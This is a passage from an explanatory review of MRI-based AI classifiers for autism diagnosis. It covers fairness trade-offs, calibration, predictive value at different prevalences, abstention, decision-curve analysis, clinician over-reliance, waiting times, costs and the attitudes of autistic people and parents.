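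The tool flags 56 boys, of whom 48 are autistic, and 44 girls, of whom 32 are autistic. A positive result is therefore correct for 86% of the boys flagged but 73% of the girls.

The developer could raise the cut-off for girls until their positive results were also right 86% of the time. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, the classifier would then identify only 56% of autistic girls, compared with 80% of autistic boys, so autistic girls would be more than twice as likely as autistic boys to be missed.

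A similar conflict arises with probabilities. Calibrated probabilities match what happens: of the girls given 70%, about 70% are autistic, and likewise for boys. Let a be the average probability that the classifier gives to autistic children and b the average that it gives to the others, and suppose that a and b are the same for both sexes. If the probabilities are calibrated, the average for all boys must equal the share of boys who are autistic, and the same must hold for girls:

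0.6a + 0.4b = 0.6

0.4a + 0.6b = 0.4

The only solution is a = 1 and b = 0, so the classifier would have to give every autistic child 100% and every other child 0%, without any mistakes. The same is true for any two different rates of autism. When the rates differ, an imperfect classifier can be calibrated for both sexes, or it can give the same average probability to autistic boys and autistic girls, and to non-autistic boys and non-autistic girls, but it cannot do both.

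A clinic can still make sensitivity equal for girls and boys by keeping the calibrated probabilities and using a separate cut-off for each sex. The cut-off would normally be lower for girls, so a girl with a probability of 45% might be flagged when a boy with the same probability was not. This could be reasonable for ordering a waiting list, where the main harm is a long delay for an autistic child whom the classifier misses. When a clinician explains a result to parents, it matters more that a probability of 45% means the same for a girl as for a boy. Developers should choose which kind of equality to aim for before they see the test results, because afterwards they could report whichever kind their classifier happened to achieve.

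## Calibration and predictive value: what a score means for one patient

Three measures are easy to confuse when a clinician explains a child's scan result to parents. The AUC describes how well the classifier ranks people, so it doesn't describe an individual child. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match actual rates, and so determines whether parents can trust a probability of 70%. Predictive value is the share of "autism" results, or of "not autism" results, that are correct.

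A classifier can rank people well and still give them the wrong probabilities. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged. Their example is a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women whose data were not used to build it, the model had an AUC of 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied.

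### How often a result is right

Schielen and colleagues report a pooled sensitivity of 76.0% and specificity of 75.7%. These figures are probably too high for a new hospital, but they can be used for a worked example. In a research sample where half the participants are autistic, 76% of positive results are correct. That percentage changes a great deal when the same classifier is used where autism is much more or less common.

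The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that about 1 in 31 eight-year-olds in 16 American communities had been identified as autistic in 2022. Suppose 3,100 such children are scanned and 100 of them are autistic. The classifier flags 76 of the 100. It also flags 729 (24.3%) of the 3,000 who are not autistic. Only 76 of the 805 positive results, about 9%, are correct.

| Who has the scan | Share who are autistic | "Autism" is right | "Not autism" is right |
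|---|---|---|---|
| Research sample | 50% | 76% | 76% |
| Eight-year-olds in general | 3.2% | 9% | 99% |
| Children referred to an autism clinic | 60% | 82% | 68% |

The 99% for negative results is only about two points above the 97% that anyone would get by saying "not autism" about every eight-year-old. The 9% for positive results depends on how common autism is locally. CDC's figures ranged from 1 in 103 children in Laredo, Texas, to 1 in 19 in California, and a positive result would be right about 3% of the time in Laredo and 15% in California.

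In a clinic, by contrast, a positive result is usually right, but nearly a third of the children with a negative result are autistic. The 60% prevalence in the table may be low. In *Concordance of Diagnosis of Autism Spectrum Disorder Made by Pediatricians*, a specialist team diagnosed autism in 72 of 106 referred children (68%), and *Predictors of age at diagnosis in autism spectrum disorders* reports 237 diagnoses among 324 referrals (73%). At 73% prevalence, a negative result would be right only 54% of the time.

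### Bayes' rule in odds form

There is a quicker way to do these sums, which also works for one child. The odds of autism are the probability that the child is autistic divided by the probability that the child is not, so 60% is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how often autistic and non-autistic people get that result:

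- Positive result: sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.760 / 0.243 = 3.13
- Negative result: (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.240 / 0.757 = 0.32

In the clinic, a positive result raises the probability of autism from 60% to 82%, and a negative result lowers it to 32%. Among eight-year-olds in general, a positive result raises it from about 3% to 9%.

The rule also shows how accurate a classifier would have to be. For a positive result to raise the probability of autism to 95%, the odds must rise from 1.5 to 19, which requires a likelihood ratio of 12.7. A classifier with 80% sensitivity would need about 94% specificity to reach that ratio. For a negative result to lower the probability to 5%, the likelihood ratio would have to be 0.035, about a ninth of its present value. A classifier with 90% specificity would then have to correctly identify 97% of autistic children.

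A clinician might start from an estimate for the individual patient instead of the clinic's average. If the history and observation suggest an 80% chance of autism (odds of 4 to 1), a positive scan would seem to raise the probability to 93%. That figure is correct only if the scan adds information the clinician has not already used. If the classifier partly detects head movement, and the clinician has already taken the child's restlessness into account, the calculation counts the same evidence twice.

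### Why these figures will probably not hold in a clinic

Using Bayes' rule to adjust for a different share of autistic people assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The pooled figures come from comparisons with healthy volunteers, and spectrum bias probably makes them too high for a clinic. If specificity fell to 60% in the clinic and sensitivity did not change, the likelihood ratio for a positive result would fall from 3.13 to 1.9. If 60% of the children there were autistic, a positive result would then be right 74% of the time instead of 82%.

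Itahashi and colleagues' classifier flagged 63% of autistic people and 58% of people with ADHD, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.09 for telling the two apart. If 60% of a clinic's patients were autistic and the rest had ADHD, a positive result would raise the probability of autism from 60% to 62%.

### One probability for each person

Predictive value treats everyone with a positive result alike, whether the score was just over the cut-off or far above it. Suppose that scores follow a bell-shaped distribution in each group, with equal spread, and that the cut-off lies halfway between the two averages. An accuracy of 76% then corresponds to an effect size d of about 1.4, and the likelihood ratio for a particular score is:

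likelihood ratio = exp(d × distance above the cut-off, in standard deviations)

A child who scores exactly at the cut-off has a likelihood ratio of 1, so in the clinic the probability of autism stays at 60%. A child with the average score for autistic people has a ratio of about 2.7 and a probability of 80%, and a child one standard deviation above that average has a ratio of about 11 and a probability of 94%. The tool classifies all three as "autism", but none has the 82% probability given in the table.

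Many classifiers already produce a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. But a classifier trained on a half-autistic dataset learns, in effect, that anyone who enters the scanner has a 50% chance of being autistic. Its numbers need correcting wherever the true share is different. Because the odds started at 1 in training, the correction is to multiply them by the odds in the new setting:

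| Probability from a classifier trained on balanced data | Corrected for eight-year-olds in general | Corrected for a clinic where 60% are autistic |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 39% |
| 50% | 3% | 60% |
| 70% | 7% | 78% |
| 90% | 23% | 93% |

Parents told "90%" after a scan in a general screening programme would be badly misled. Correcting that figure for the screening population works only if the classifier's probabilities were accurate for the training population and non-autistic people in the two populations have similar scans.

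### How to measure calibration

The most direct check of calibration is a calibration plot, also called a reliability diagram. Researchers sort people by predicted probability, divide them into perhaps ten groups, and plot the share of each group who are autistic against the group's average prediction. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. If 100 people have an average prediction of 70% and 55 of them are autistic, the point lies below the diagonal because the classifier overestimated their probability of being autistic. Even with 100 people, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 45% to 65%, so researchers can detect only large errors in small groups.

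Two numbers summarise the plot. Both come from fitting a line to the log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds of autism = a + b × predicted log-odds

The slope b should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, as expected when a model has fitted its training data too closely. With a slope of 0.5 and no other error, 75% of people given a 90% probability of autism are autistic, as are 25% of those given a 10% probability. The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is fixed at 1, and it should be 0. A positive value means that the predictions are too low on average. For the ovarian tumour model, Van Calster and colleagues found a slope of 0.93, which is close to ideal, and an intercept of 0.81. That intercept multiplies the odds by about 2.2, so a woman whose predicted risk was 10% had a true risk nearer 20%.

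Van Calster and colleagues recommend a calibration plot with confidence intervals over any single summary. One popular summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps between predicted and observed shares, and its value depends on how researchers group the patients. Van Calster and colleagues also describe a stricter standard, under which the probabilities are right for every combination of patient characteristics. They consider this unachievable in practice, but a developer can at least draw separate plots for girls and boys, or for younger and older children.

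The Brier score and log loss both measure ranking and calibration together, and lower is better for each. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth, counting autism as 1 and no autism as 0. A prediction of 80% scores 0.04 if the person is autistic and 0.64 if not. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct answer. It penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong prediction of 80% scores 1.6, and a wrong prediction of 99% scores 4.6.

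Brier scores and log loss need to be compared with those of a program that gives everyone the same probability, equal to the proportion of autistic people in the group. In a sample where half the people are autistic, that program would give everyone 50% and have a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.693. Among eight-year-olds in general, it would give every child 3.2% and have a Brier score of 0.031, so a low Brier score there could come from a classifier that cannot tell autistic children from others.

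### What researchers have found in brain scans

Researchers have rarely made these checks. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* (Morgado, 2026) cites a systematic review of brain-imaging models for psychiatric diagnosis that found none of its included studies had assessed calibration.

An experiment on cocaine use disorder suggests what such checks might find. Pakravan (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning*, trained a neural network on functional scans of 138 people, 74 of whom had the disorder. It was 80% accurate, but it was up to 95% confident in some of its wrong classifications, and its expected calibration error was 0.127. Pakravan calls this severe overconfidence, but the evidence is weaker than that. Even a well-calibrated model should be wrong about one in twenty of the people it classifies with 95% confidence, and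 a perfectly calibrated model tested on 138 people, in five equal groups, would show a calibration error of about 0.06 by chance.

For autism, the most informative test is the September 2026 study *A Hybrid Spatial Statistical Learning Framework for Individualized Probability Estimation*, by Montserrat Fuentes and Veronica Patterson. It used data from 860 people (397 autistic) at 20 ABIDE sites and held out whole sites for testing. One model used functional connectivity, another used 20 summaries of each person's brain network, and a small third model used age, sex and head movement. The "hybrid" probability was a weighted average of the three, with 80% of the weight on the connectivity model and 10% on each of the others.

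| Measure at held-out sites | Connectivity model | Hybrid | 50% for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.646 | 0.647 | 0.5 |
| Brier score | 0.256 | 0.243 | 0.25 |
| Log loss | 0.733 | 0.684 | 0.693 |

The connectivity model ranked people better than chance, but its probabilities were worse than giving everyone 50%, and it was too confident at unfamiliar sites. The hybrid did better, with an improved Brier score at 18 of the 20 sites, but it was only slightly better than giving everyone 50%.

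Fuentes and Patterson attribute the improvement to combining information at several scales, but a simpler explanation, that averaging made the predictions less extreme, fits the numbers equally well. The network summaries had an AUC of 0.469, so they carried no useful information about who was autistic, and averaging with an uninformative model mostly pulls predictions towards the middle. If the connectivity model's probabilities had a roughly bell-shaped distribution in each group, moving each one a fifth of the way towards 50% would alone have lowered the Brier score to about 0.243. Their simulations also favoured the hybrid, but they generated the simulated diagnoses from all three kinds of information, which guaranteed that each kind had something to add.

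The study's predictors also included head movement, so a restless child's probability could change for a reason unrelated to the brain. Two of the three models weighted the autistic and comparison groups equally in training, so their probabilities apply to a population in which half the people are autistic. Fuentes and Patterson show calibration curves but do not report a slope or an intercept, so it is hard to tell how much overconfidence remained.

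Better calibration could not make this classifier very informative. With an AUC of 0.647, and assuming bell-shaped scores, correct probabilities would lie between about 25% and 75% for 95% of people in a sample where half have autism. For nearly every family, the odds of autism would be between about 1 to 3 and 3 to 1.

### Recalibration

Miscalibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. In logistic recalibration, which is close to what machine-learning researchers call Platt scaling, a hospital applies the finished classifier to local patients whose diagnoses it knows. It then estimates a and b in the equation above and uses the fitted line to convert every later prediction. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, a raw 90% becomes 75%. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUC does not change.

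Temperature scaling is a simpler version that divides every log-odds by one number, the temperature. It can correct overconfidence but not a wrong base rate, because a prediction of 50% stays at 50% whatever the temperature. Pakravan warns that it often fails for graph neural networks, which pass information between connected brain regions and are now common in this field.

Recalibration takes more data than adjusting for a new scanner. It also requires patients who have been assessed for autism, not only healthy volunteers, because the hospital has to know how often patients with a given score turn out to be autistic. With 100 assessed patients, 60 of them autistic, the 95% confidence interval for the base rate runs from 50% to 70%. The calibration slope is harder to estimate. For a classifier with an AUC of 0.65 and a true slope of 1, the estimate from 100 patients could fall between about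 0.3 and 1.7. Narrowing that range to between 0.8 and 1.2 would take about 1,000 patients.

A single recalibration does not last indefinitely. *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection Across Domains* (2026), a review of a field with similar scanner problems, notes that calibration often gets worse in a new setting even when accuracy is maintained, and recommends checking it again after adapting a model to a new site. A change in referrals would also worsen calibration. If local doctors began referring more children with milder difficulties, the share who were autistic might fall, and the old probabilities would be too high.

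### Returning no result

A classifier can return "no result" when a person's score is close to the cut-off and leave that person's diagnosis to the ordinary assessment. Canvas Dx, an American autism aid that uses questionnaires and videos instead of scans, already does this. This is called abstention or selective prediction, and it makes the remaining answers more accurate. The table shows the effect for the bell-shaped score distributions described above, in a sample where half the people are autistic.

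| Scores that get no result | People who get an answer | Accuracy among them | Correct answers per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% | 76 |
| Within 0.5 standard deviations of the cut-off | 69% | 83% | 58 |
| Within 1 standard deviation | 43% | 90% | 38 |
| Within 1.5 standard deviations | 23% | 94% | 21 |

The classifier is the same in every row, so a developer could advertise 94% accuracy without improving the classifier, by giving no answer for three people in four. An accuracy figure for a tool that abstains means little unless it is reported with the share of people who get no answer, and the accuracy of two such tools can be compared only if they answer for the same share of people.

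Unusable scans add to the share of children who get no answer. Under the lenient movement rule in the Baltimore study, 28.5% of autistic children had no usable scan. If the classifier also abstained within one standard deviation of the cut-off, about 31 of every 100 autistic children would get an answer, and 27 would get a correct one.

Conformal prediction offers a more formal way to abstain. Developers run the classifier on people with known diagnoses who were not in the training data, and record the probability it gives to each person's true diagnosis. They find the value that 90% of these probabilities exceed, for example 0.31. For a new person, the output lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.31. Someone with a 0.85 probability of autism gets "autism" alone, while someone with a 0.60 probability gets both "autism" and "not autism", which amounts to no result.

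The list will contain the right diagnosis for about 90% of new people, provided that they resemble the people used to set the value. A list with both diagnoses always counts as right, so accuracy is lower among people who get a single diagnosis. For the classifier in the table, about 65% of people would get a single diagnosis, and 85% of those diagnoses would be correct. The 90% guarantee would fail if a developer set the value on ABIDE volunteers and then used it on a clinic's patients. It is also an average over everyone, so it could hold overall but fail for girls.

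A score far from the cut-off can also be unreliable. A classifier might give an extreme score to a scan unlike those it was trained on, such as one from an unfamiliar scanner or from a child much younger than anyone in the training data. Pakravan describes several ways to detect this, such as training several networks separately and measuring how much they disagree about the same person. A tool could then return no result for people on whom the networks disagreed, even if the average score was far from the cut-off.

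Abstention helps a clinic most if the classifier still gives confident answers for children whose diagnosis clinicians are unsure about. It would help much less if the classifier abstained on those same children, because its answers would then go mainly to families whose child's diagnosis was already clear. Researchers could test this by asking clinicians to record how certain they are before they see the scan result, then reporting the classifier's accuracy and abstention rate separately for the uncertain cases.

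## Clinical utility: whether using the tool improves care

A test has clinical utility if patients do better when clinicians use it than when they don't. A scan could be perfectly accurate and still have no clinical utility. A much less accurate scan could have some if using it got help sooner to children who needed it.

A scan result can help a child only if it changes what the clinician thinks, the clinician acts differently because of it, and the new action leaves the child better off. Suppose a paediatrician believes a six-year-old has a language disorder, but a positive scan persuades her to refer him to an autism team. The team diagnoses autism, and his school gives him support he would not otherwise have had. The scan would have made no difference if she had already planned to refer him, and the family would have gained little beyond the diagnosis if the school had no support to offer.

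Researchers have hardly studied these steps for brain scans. Morgado cites a review that rated 83.1% of neuroimaging models for psychiatric diagnosis at high risk of bias and none as applicable to clinical practice. Most of the evidence therefore comes from other autism tools and other areas of medicine.

### When scanning beats assessing everyone

Decision-curve analysis is a way to estimate whether acting on a test result would do more good than ignoring it. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain that it compares the test with two simple policies, acting on everyone and acting on no one. The user has to choose a threshold, t. In an autism clinic, t is the lowest probability of autism at which one would still offer a full assessment. The score for each policy is:

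net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of children, the true positives are autistic children who get an assessment, and the false positives are non-autistic children who get one. The term t / (1 − t) is the weight given to an unneeded assessment relative to a useful one. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so he regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A clinic with t = 20% likewise regards missing one autistic child as being as bad as four unneeded assessments.

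Consider 100 children at a clinic where 60 are autistic, with the sensitivity of 76.0% and specificity of 75.7% that Schielen and colleagues found across the field:

| Policy | Autistic children assessed | Non-autistic children assessed | Net benefit at t = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 − 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.50 |
| Assess only children with a positive scan | 45.6 | 9.7 | 0.456 − 0.097 × 0.25 = 0.43 |
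| Assess no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A net benefit of 0.50 is equivalent to finding 50 autistic children in every 100 with no unneeded assessments. Scanning has a lower net benefit, so this clinic would do better to assess every child without scanning.

This is because the scan changes what happens only to children with a negative result, and 32% of them are autistic. A clinic that offers an assessment to anyone with a 20% chance of autism would want to assess them too. Scanning is better only if the clinic's threshold, t, is above about 32%. The scan spares about 30 non-autistic children an assessment but misses 14 autistic children, so it is worthwhile only if missing one autistic child is considered no worse than about two unneeded assessments.

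Some health services might accept that trade-off. At t = 50%, where a missed child and an unneeded assessment count equally, scanning scores 0.36 and assessing everyone scores 0.20. But calling these assessments "unneeded" understates their value, because most non-autistic children at an autism clinic have some other difficulty, which the team may be the first to identify.

At t = 20%, scanning would be the better policy if the scan had the same specificity but a sensitivity above about 87%. However, the calculation so far ignores the burden of the scan itself. To include it, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients one would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect. If the answer were 50 children, the clinic would subtract 1/50 = 0.02 from the scan's net benefit, and scanning would be the better policy only at t above about 35%.

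### What a scan adds to cheaper information

A scan is useful to clinicians only if it improves on the judgement they would make from the referral letter, the parents' account, questionnaires and their own impression of the child.

The best test of this kind in autism used eye tracking. *Eye-Tracking Biomarkers and Autism Diagnosis in Primary Care* (Keehn, Monahan and colleagues, 2024) reports on 146 children aged 14 to 48 months whom doctors had referred for an autism evaluation in Indiana. Primary care clinicians with special training made a diagnosis and rated how certain they were. The children then did five short tasks while a camera recorded measures such as how long they watched videos without people and how their pupils reacted to light. Psychologists who did not know the clinicians' diagnosis made the reference diagnosis.

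Eye tracking alone had a sensitivity of 77.5% and a specificity of 77.3%, almost the same as the pooled MRI figures. But the eye-tracking figures come from referred children, many of whom had other developmental conditions, rather than from a comparison with healthy volunteers.

Eye tracking also added to the clinicians' judgement. Keehn and colleagues' counts imply that the clinicians alone were wrong about 39 of the 146 children. A decision tree that combined their diagnosis, their certainty and the eye tracking was wrong about 13 of the 127 children it classified, and referred the other 19 to a specialist. In ten cases, the clinician had ruled out autism but more than one eye-tracking measure was positive, and all ten children were autistic. Keehn and colleagues built and tested the tree on the same children, so it would probably make more mistakes with new ones.

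No one appears to have published a comparable study of an MRI classifier. The nearest evidence is from Zeevi and colleagues' American population study, where adding brain scans to information about sleep, growth and early development raised the AUC only from 0.66 to 0.68. Studies predicting treatment outcomes in psychiatry have also been discouraging. In *Prediction of depression treatment outcome from multimodal data*, brain imaging and molecular tests improved predictions modestly, and reassessing patients after two weeks of treatment helped more. In *Individual-Level Prediction of Exposure Therapy Outcome Using Structural and Functional MRI Data*, a study of 190 people with spider phobia, all but one classifier did no better than chance.

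The more accurate the cheaper tests are, the less a scan can add. In *Development and Replication of Objective Measurements of Social Visual Engagement*, eye tracking had an AUC of 0.89 in a replication group of 370 toddlers. If a clinic added a scan with an AUC of 0.70 to that test, the combined AUC would be only about 0.91, assuming that scores are normally distributed and the two tests are independent within each diagnostic group. Eye tracking is not a settled method either, and *The Diagnostic Potential of Eye Tracking to Detect Autism Spectrum Disorder* recommends using it to complement existing assessments, not alone.

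Other competing tools need even less equipment. *How AI could make autism screening more accessible* (Pappas, 2026) describes a new version of the computerised test of motor imitation that works from ordinary video, which is much easier to arrange than an MRI scan.

### How clinicians respond to an AI result

An accurate result helps only if the clinician uses it well. Clinicians may ignore good advice. They may also follow bad advice against their own judgement, an error called automation bias.

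Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested this for autism with a tool that uses no scans. Their software searches a child's clinical notes, underlines sentences that match the DSM-5 criteria, and suggests whether the child is autistic. Twenty-one clinicians, about half of them still in training, each decided whether to refer four real children for an autism evaluation, with the tool for two of them and only the notes for the other two. The researchers deliberately included cases that the tool got wrong.

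The participants made the right decision 57% of the time with the tool and 67% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But their confidence rose with the tool, from 1.09 to 1.33 on a scale from 0 to 2, a change that fell just short of statistical significance. They were about as confident after a wrong suggestion (1.40) as after a right one (1.31).

Experience seemed to matter. After a wrong suggestion, trainees were right in none of four decisions and fully trained clinicians in four of six. After a right suggestion, trainees did slightly better than trained clinicians, with 11 of 16 decisions correct against 9 of 16. Leroy and colleagues conclude that trainees relied on the tool too much, while experienced clinicians may have trusted it too little. The pattern is plausible, but trainees made only four decisions after a wrong suggestion, and they could have got all four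 wrong even if their true accuracy was almost 50%.

AI advice has produced clearer gains in skin cancer diagnosis. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* describes a randomised trial in which physicians who were not skin specialists were right 53.9% of the time with AI and 43.8% without it. Trainees outside dermatology improved most, from 30.7% to 54.7%. The review also found that studies reported effects on clinicians' decisions and workflow much more often than effects on patients' health, so even for skin cancer, far less is known about whether patients benefit.

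Clinicians can become more confident for poor reasons. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and medical students diagnosed ear conditions from images. Their average confidence rose from 3.9 to 4.2 on a six-point scale when they had advice from a fictitious AI. In one of the skin cancer studies, adding explanations to the AI's advice made clinicians more confident but no more accurate than they were with the advice alone.

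This is a concern for brain-scan classifiers because their developers often offer explanations as a safeguard. A clinician can read an underlined sentence in a child's notes and judge whether it describes a sign of autism. But she cannot compare a map highlighting the visual cortex with anything she sees in the child, so she has little basis for accepting or rejecting the score.

### Whether a scan would shorten the wait

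Long waits are the most common argument for these tools. Whether the argument works depends on what families are waiting for.

*Failure points in the early autism identification pathway* (Kurmashev and Karaieva, 2026) reviewed where delays arise for children under six and found that children are lost at every step. Children waited longer for a diagnosis when doctors responded to their parents' concerns passively or with reassurance. In one American study, clinicians referred only 31% of the children who had failed an autism screen to a specialist, although 18% later received an autism diagnosis and 59% another neurodevelopmental diagnosis. In another, only 3.7% of children with a positive screen got all the recommended referrals. A brain scan would not fix these problems, because a child has to reach a specialist service before anyone would order one.

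Children who do get a referral then face a shortage of staff. Kurmashev and Karaieva cite a British survey in which only 17.9% of services said they always met NICE's timelines. Referrals had risen by 115% between 2015 and 2019, while about three quarters of services reported that their funding had stayed the same or fallen. In one NHS study, diagnosis took 375 days on average but only 11.5 hours of professional time per child. Children spent nearly all of that year waiting for appointments rather than for more information about their brains. In The Transmitter's *Average autism diagnosis delayed by more than two years*, autism researcher Whitney Guthrie similarly attributed American delays to a need for evaluations that far exceeds the country's capacity. According to *Pediatric Autism Identification in Primary Care From 2013 to 2023* (2026), American children were on average 5.3 years old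 when their families first heard that they were autistic, and that age did not change over the decade.

Scans could still help a team choose which children to assess first. Suppose a team needs 12 months to assess 100 children, 60 of them autistic. If it sees them in random order, the average wait is 6 months. If it sees children with positive scans first, and the pooled accuracy figures hold, autistic children wait 4.8 months on average. The 14 autistic children with a negative scan wait 9.3 months on average, and the last child still waits a year. With sensitivity and specificity of 60%, closer to what classifiers have achieved at unfamiliar ABIDE sites, the average wait for autistic children falls only to 5.5 months. The team could also use a questionnaire to order the list, at almost no cost.

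To shorten the queue for everyone, the scan would have to replace some of the team's work. If a scan took 45 minutes and allowed the team to drop two of the 11.5 hours, it would save more staff time than it used. But nobody has shown which part of an assessment a team could safely drop after a scan. The team would still need to talk to the family, consider other conditions and work out what support the child needs.

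The strongest evidence that AI can speed up diagnosis comes from Canvas Dx, the aid that uses questionnaires and home videos. *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* (Sohl, Linstead and colleagues, 2025) reports on 80 children whom primary care doctors in an autism training programme assessed with the device. Diagnosis took 39 days on average, while specialist centres in Missouri had typical waits of 180 to 264 days for a first appointment. However, these doctors had already qualified to diagnose autism without the device, and the study had no comparison group whom they assessed in the usual way. Much of the time saved may therefore come from training local doctors, not from the AI. Cognoa, which makes the device, sponsored the study.

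Specialist clinics may have less to gain. In *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool*, Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu (2026) tried the same device at a Washington clinic where families waited more than a year. Each of the 28 children still saw a specialist for an evaluation of about an hour, and the researchers did not measure whether waits became shorter.

### What scanning would cost

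Morgado notes that economic evaluations of AI in psychiatry are rare, and that studies have not assessed the cost of installing, maintaining and retraining the systems. Scanning the 294,792 people with an open referral in England for 45 minutes each would take 100 MRI scanners, each running 50 hours a week, about 44 weeks, and hospitals also need those scanners for people with cancer, strokes and injuries.

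The hospital would also have to scan volunteers to adjust the classifier to its machine, repeat some failed scans and prepare children to lie still. A radiologist would have to check each scan for signs of disease. *Which Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder Have Abnormal Brain MRI Findings* cites a series of 181 children in which 7.2% had significant abnormalities. Some of those children may benefit from having them found, but in a large programme every unclear finding would lead to more appointments and some needless worry.

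The cost would matter most where services are poorest. *Artificial intelligence, autism care, and health equity* describes a severe shortage of specialists in low- and middle-income countries. MRI scanners are usually scarce there too, so a tool that needs one would widen access less than a phone-based tool.

### Whether earlier action helps

Even if a scan did lead to an earlier diagnosis, the child would benefit only if useful support followed. Kurmashev and Karaieva describe a randomised trial in which parents learned to deliver an individualised programme. Children who started at 18 months gained more in language, social communication and daily living skills than those who started at 27 months. But Kurmashev and Karaieva also cite a later meta-analysis, which found that very early programmes do not produce consistently large improvements by age three.

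These trials concern toddlers, and the youngest person in ABIDE is five, so developers cannot use them to argue for classifiers trained on ABIDE. For older children and adults, the benefit would have to come from other things, such as changes at school or work, or anxiety treatment adapted for autism.

Support can sometimes start before a diagnosis. Kurmashev and Karaieva recommend starting it when a child's needs become clear. *The best way we can stop suicides*, a British survey of the autism community, found that participants typically favoured giving autism-specific help to people still waiting for an assessment. If services did this, an earlier diagnosis from a scan would matter less.

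### The harms of a wrong result

A full assessment would correct many of the scan's errors, provided that the clinicians did not let the scan sway them.

A false negative could move a child down the waiting list or off it. It could also reassure a doctor who was already inclined to wait, and such reassurance is associated with longer delays. A false positive could lead to a wrong diagnosis and leave the child's real difficulty, such as a language disorder or anxiety, untreated.

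Washington, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Parent attitudes towards predictive testing for autism*, asked 55 parents of infants about a hypothetical MRI test that would predict autism in the first year of life. Among parents who already had an autistic child, 97% wanted the test, and the rest wanted it if they had concerns about their baby. Among the other parents, 68% wanted it and 28% would want it if they had concerns. Most hoped to prepare themselves and to join waiting lists for therapy sooner. The parents with an autistic child were already taking part in a brain imaging study of infants, so they were probably more interested in such a test than most parents.

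About three quarters of the parents who answered said that a false negative would cause more stress than a false positive. Many also worried that even a correct result could give the child a label that was hard to remove, lead other people to discriminate against the child, or lower their own expectations of the child and so help make the prediction come true. The researchers did not tell parents how accurate the test would be, so the interviews are evidence of interest in a good test, not in any existing one.

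Parents may also misunderstand what a positive result means. In *Now I have to act on that*, many parents treated a positive result as a diagnosis and assumed it would entitle their child to services, although the interviewers had worded their questions to avoid this misunderstanding. Under current rules, a positive result often would not entitle a child to services, so a family could have a worrying prediction but no diagnosis or help.

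### What autistic people think of biological tests

The surveys of autistic people mostly concern genetic tests. In *Exploring community perspectives on autism genetics research*, 83% of the autistic adults surveyed thought genetic testing could increase discrimination, only 24% thought it could increase acceptance, and 49% opposed it altogether. Parents in other studies were generally positive because they hoped for an explanation and better treatments.

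*Does genetic testing impact stigma in autism* reports a survey of 461 autistic adults, most of whom did not want a genetic test even though they believed genes contribute to autism. Among those who had taken one, 71% said it had not made their families more accepting. In a smaller interview study, however, some participants thought a test could reduce stigma by confirming their diagnosis.

Some of the opposition comes from fear of eugenics. In *Contributing to an autism biobank*, some researchers dismissed this fear as "nonsense", while others imagined a future in which families would be offered "preventive measures" after genetic screening. Scanning a ten-year-old does not raise the issue in the same way as scanning a fetus, which could affect whether the child is born. Researchers have already begun to compare fetal brain scans of children later diagnosed with autism with those of other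 children.

Discrimination is a more immediate concern for brain scans. Hospitals keep scans for years, so someone who had an MRI for headaches might later receive an autism score without asking for one. Morgado also objects that a classifier measures how far a person is from the majority in its training data, which does not show whether the difference is a disorder. Developers can reply that clinicians would still judge whether a person has difficulties in daily life, but that holds only while clinicians remain free to overrule the score.

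*Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum* reports that caregivers are more favourable to early identification but want clear information and counselling with it. Autistic adults and caregivers do not speak for each other, because autistic adults know what it is like to live with the diagnosis, while parents have to decide on behalf of a child who may later object.

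### The best case for the tools

The developers of the best-known classifiers do not propose to replace clinicians. In the University of Plymouth's announcement, Amir Aly, who supervised the research, suggests that after further validation the model could help prioritise assessments and tailor support. His colleague Rohit Shankar calls the current systems early prototypes.

The best argument for using brain scans is that they provide evidence that does not depend on a parent's memory, a child's mood on the day or an adult's ability to hide their difficulties. This could be valuable for adults whose early history nobody can supply, and for children whose assessment leaves the team unsure. Keehn and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians are not completely certain about 30 to 40% of autism diagnoses, approximately.

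Decision-curve analysis supports this use much better than it supports screening out referrals. Suppose a team thinks, after a full assessment, that each of 100 children has a 50% chance of being autistic, and considers a wrong diagnosis as bad as a missed one, so t = 50%. Diagnosing all or none of the children gives a net benefit of 0. Basing the diagnosis on a scan with the pooled accuracy would give 0.38 − 0.12 = 0.26, equivalent to 26 correct diagnoses per 100 children and no wrong ones. Even with sensitivity and specificity of 60%, the net benefit would be 0.10.

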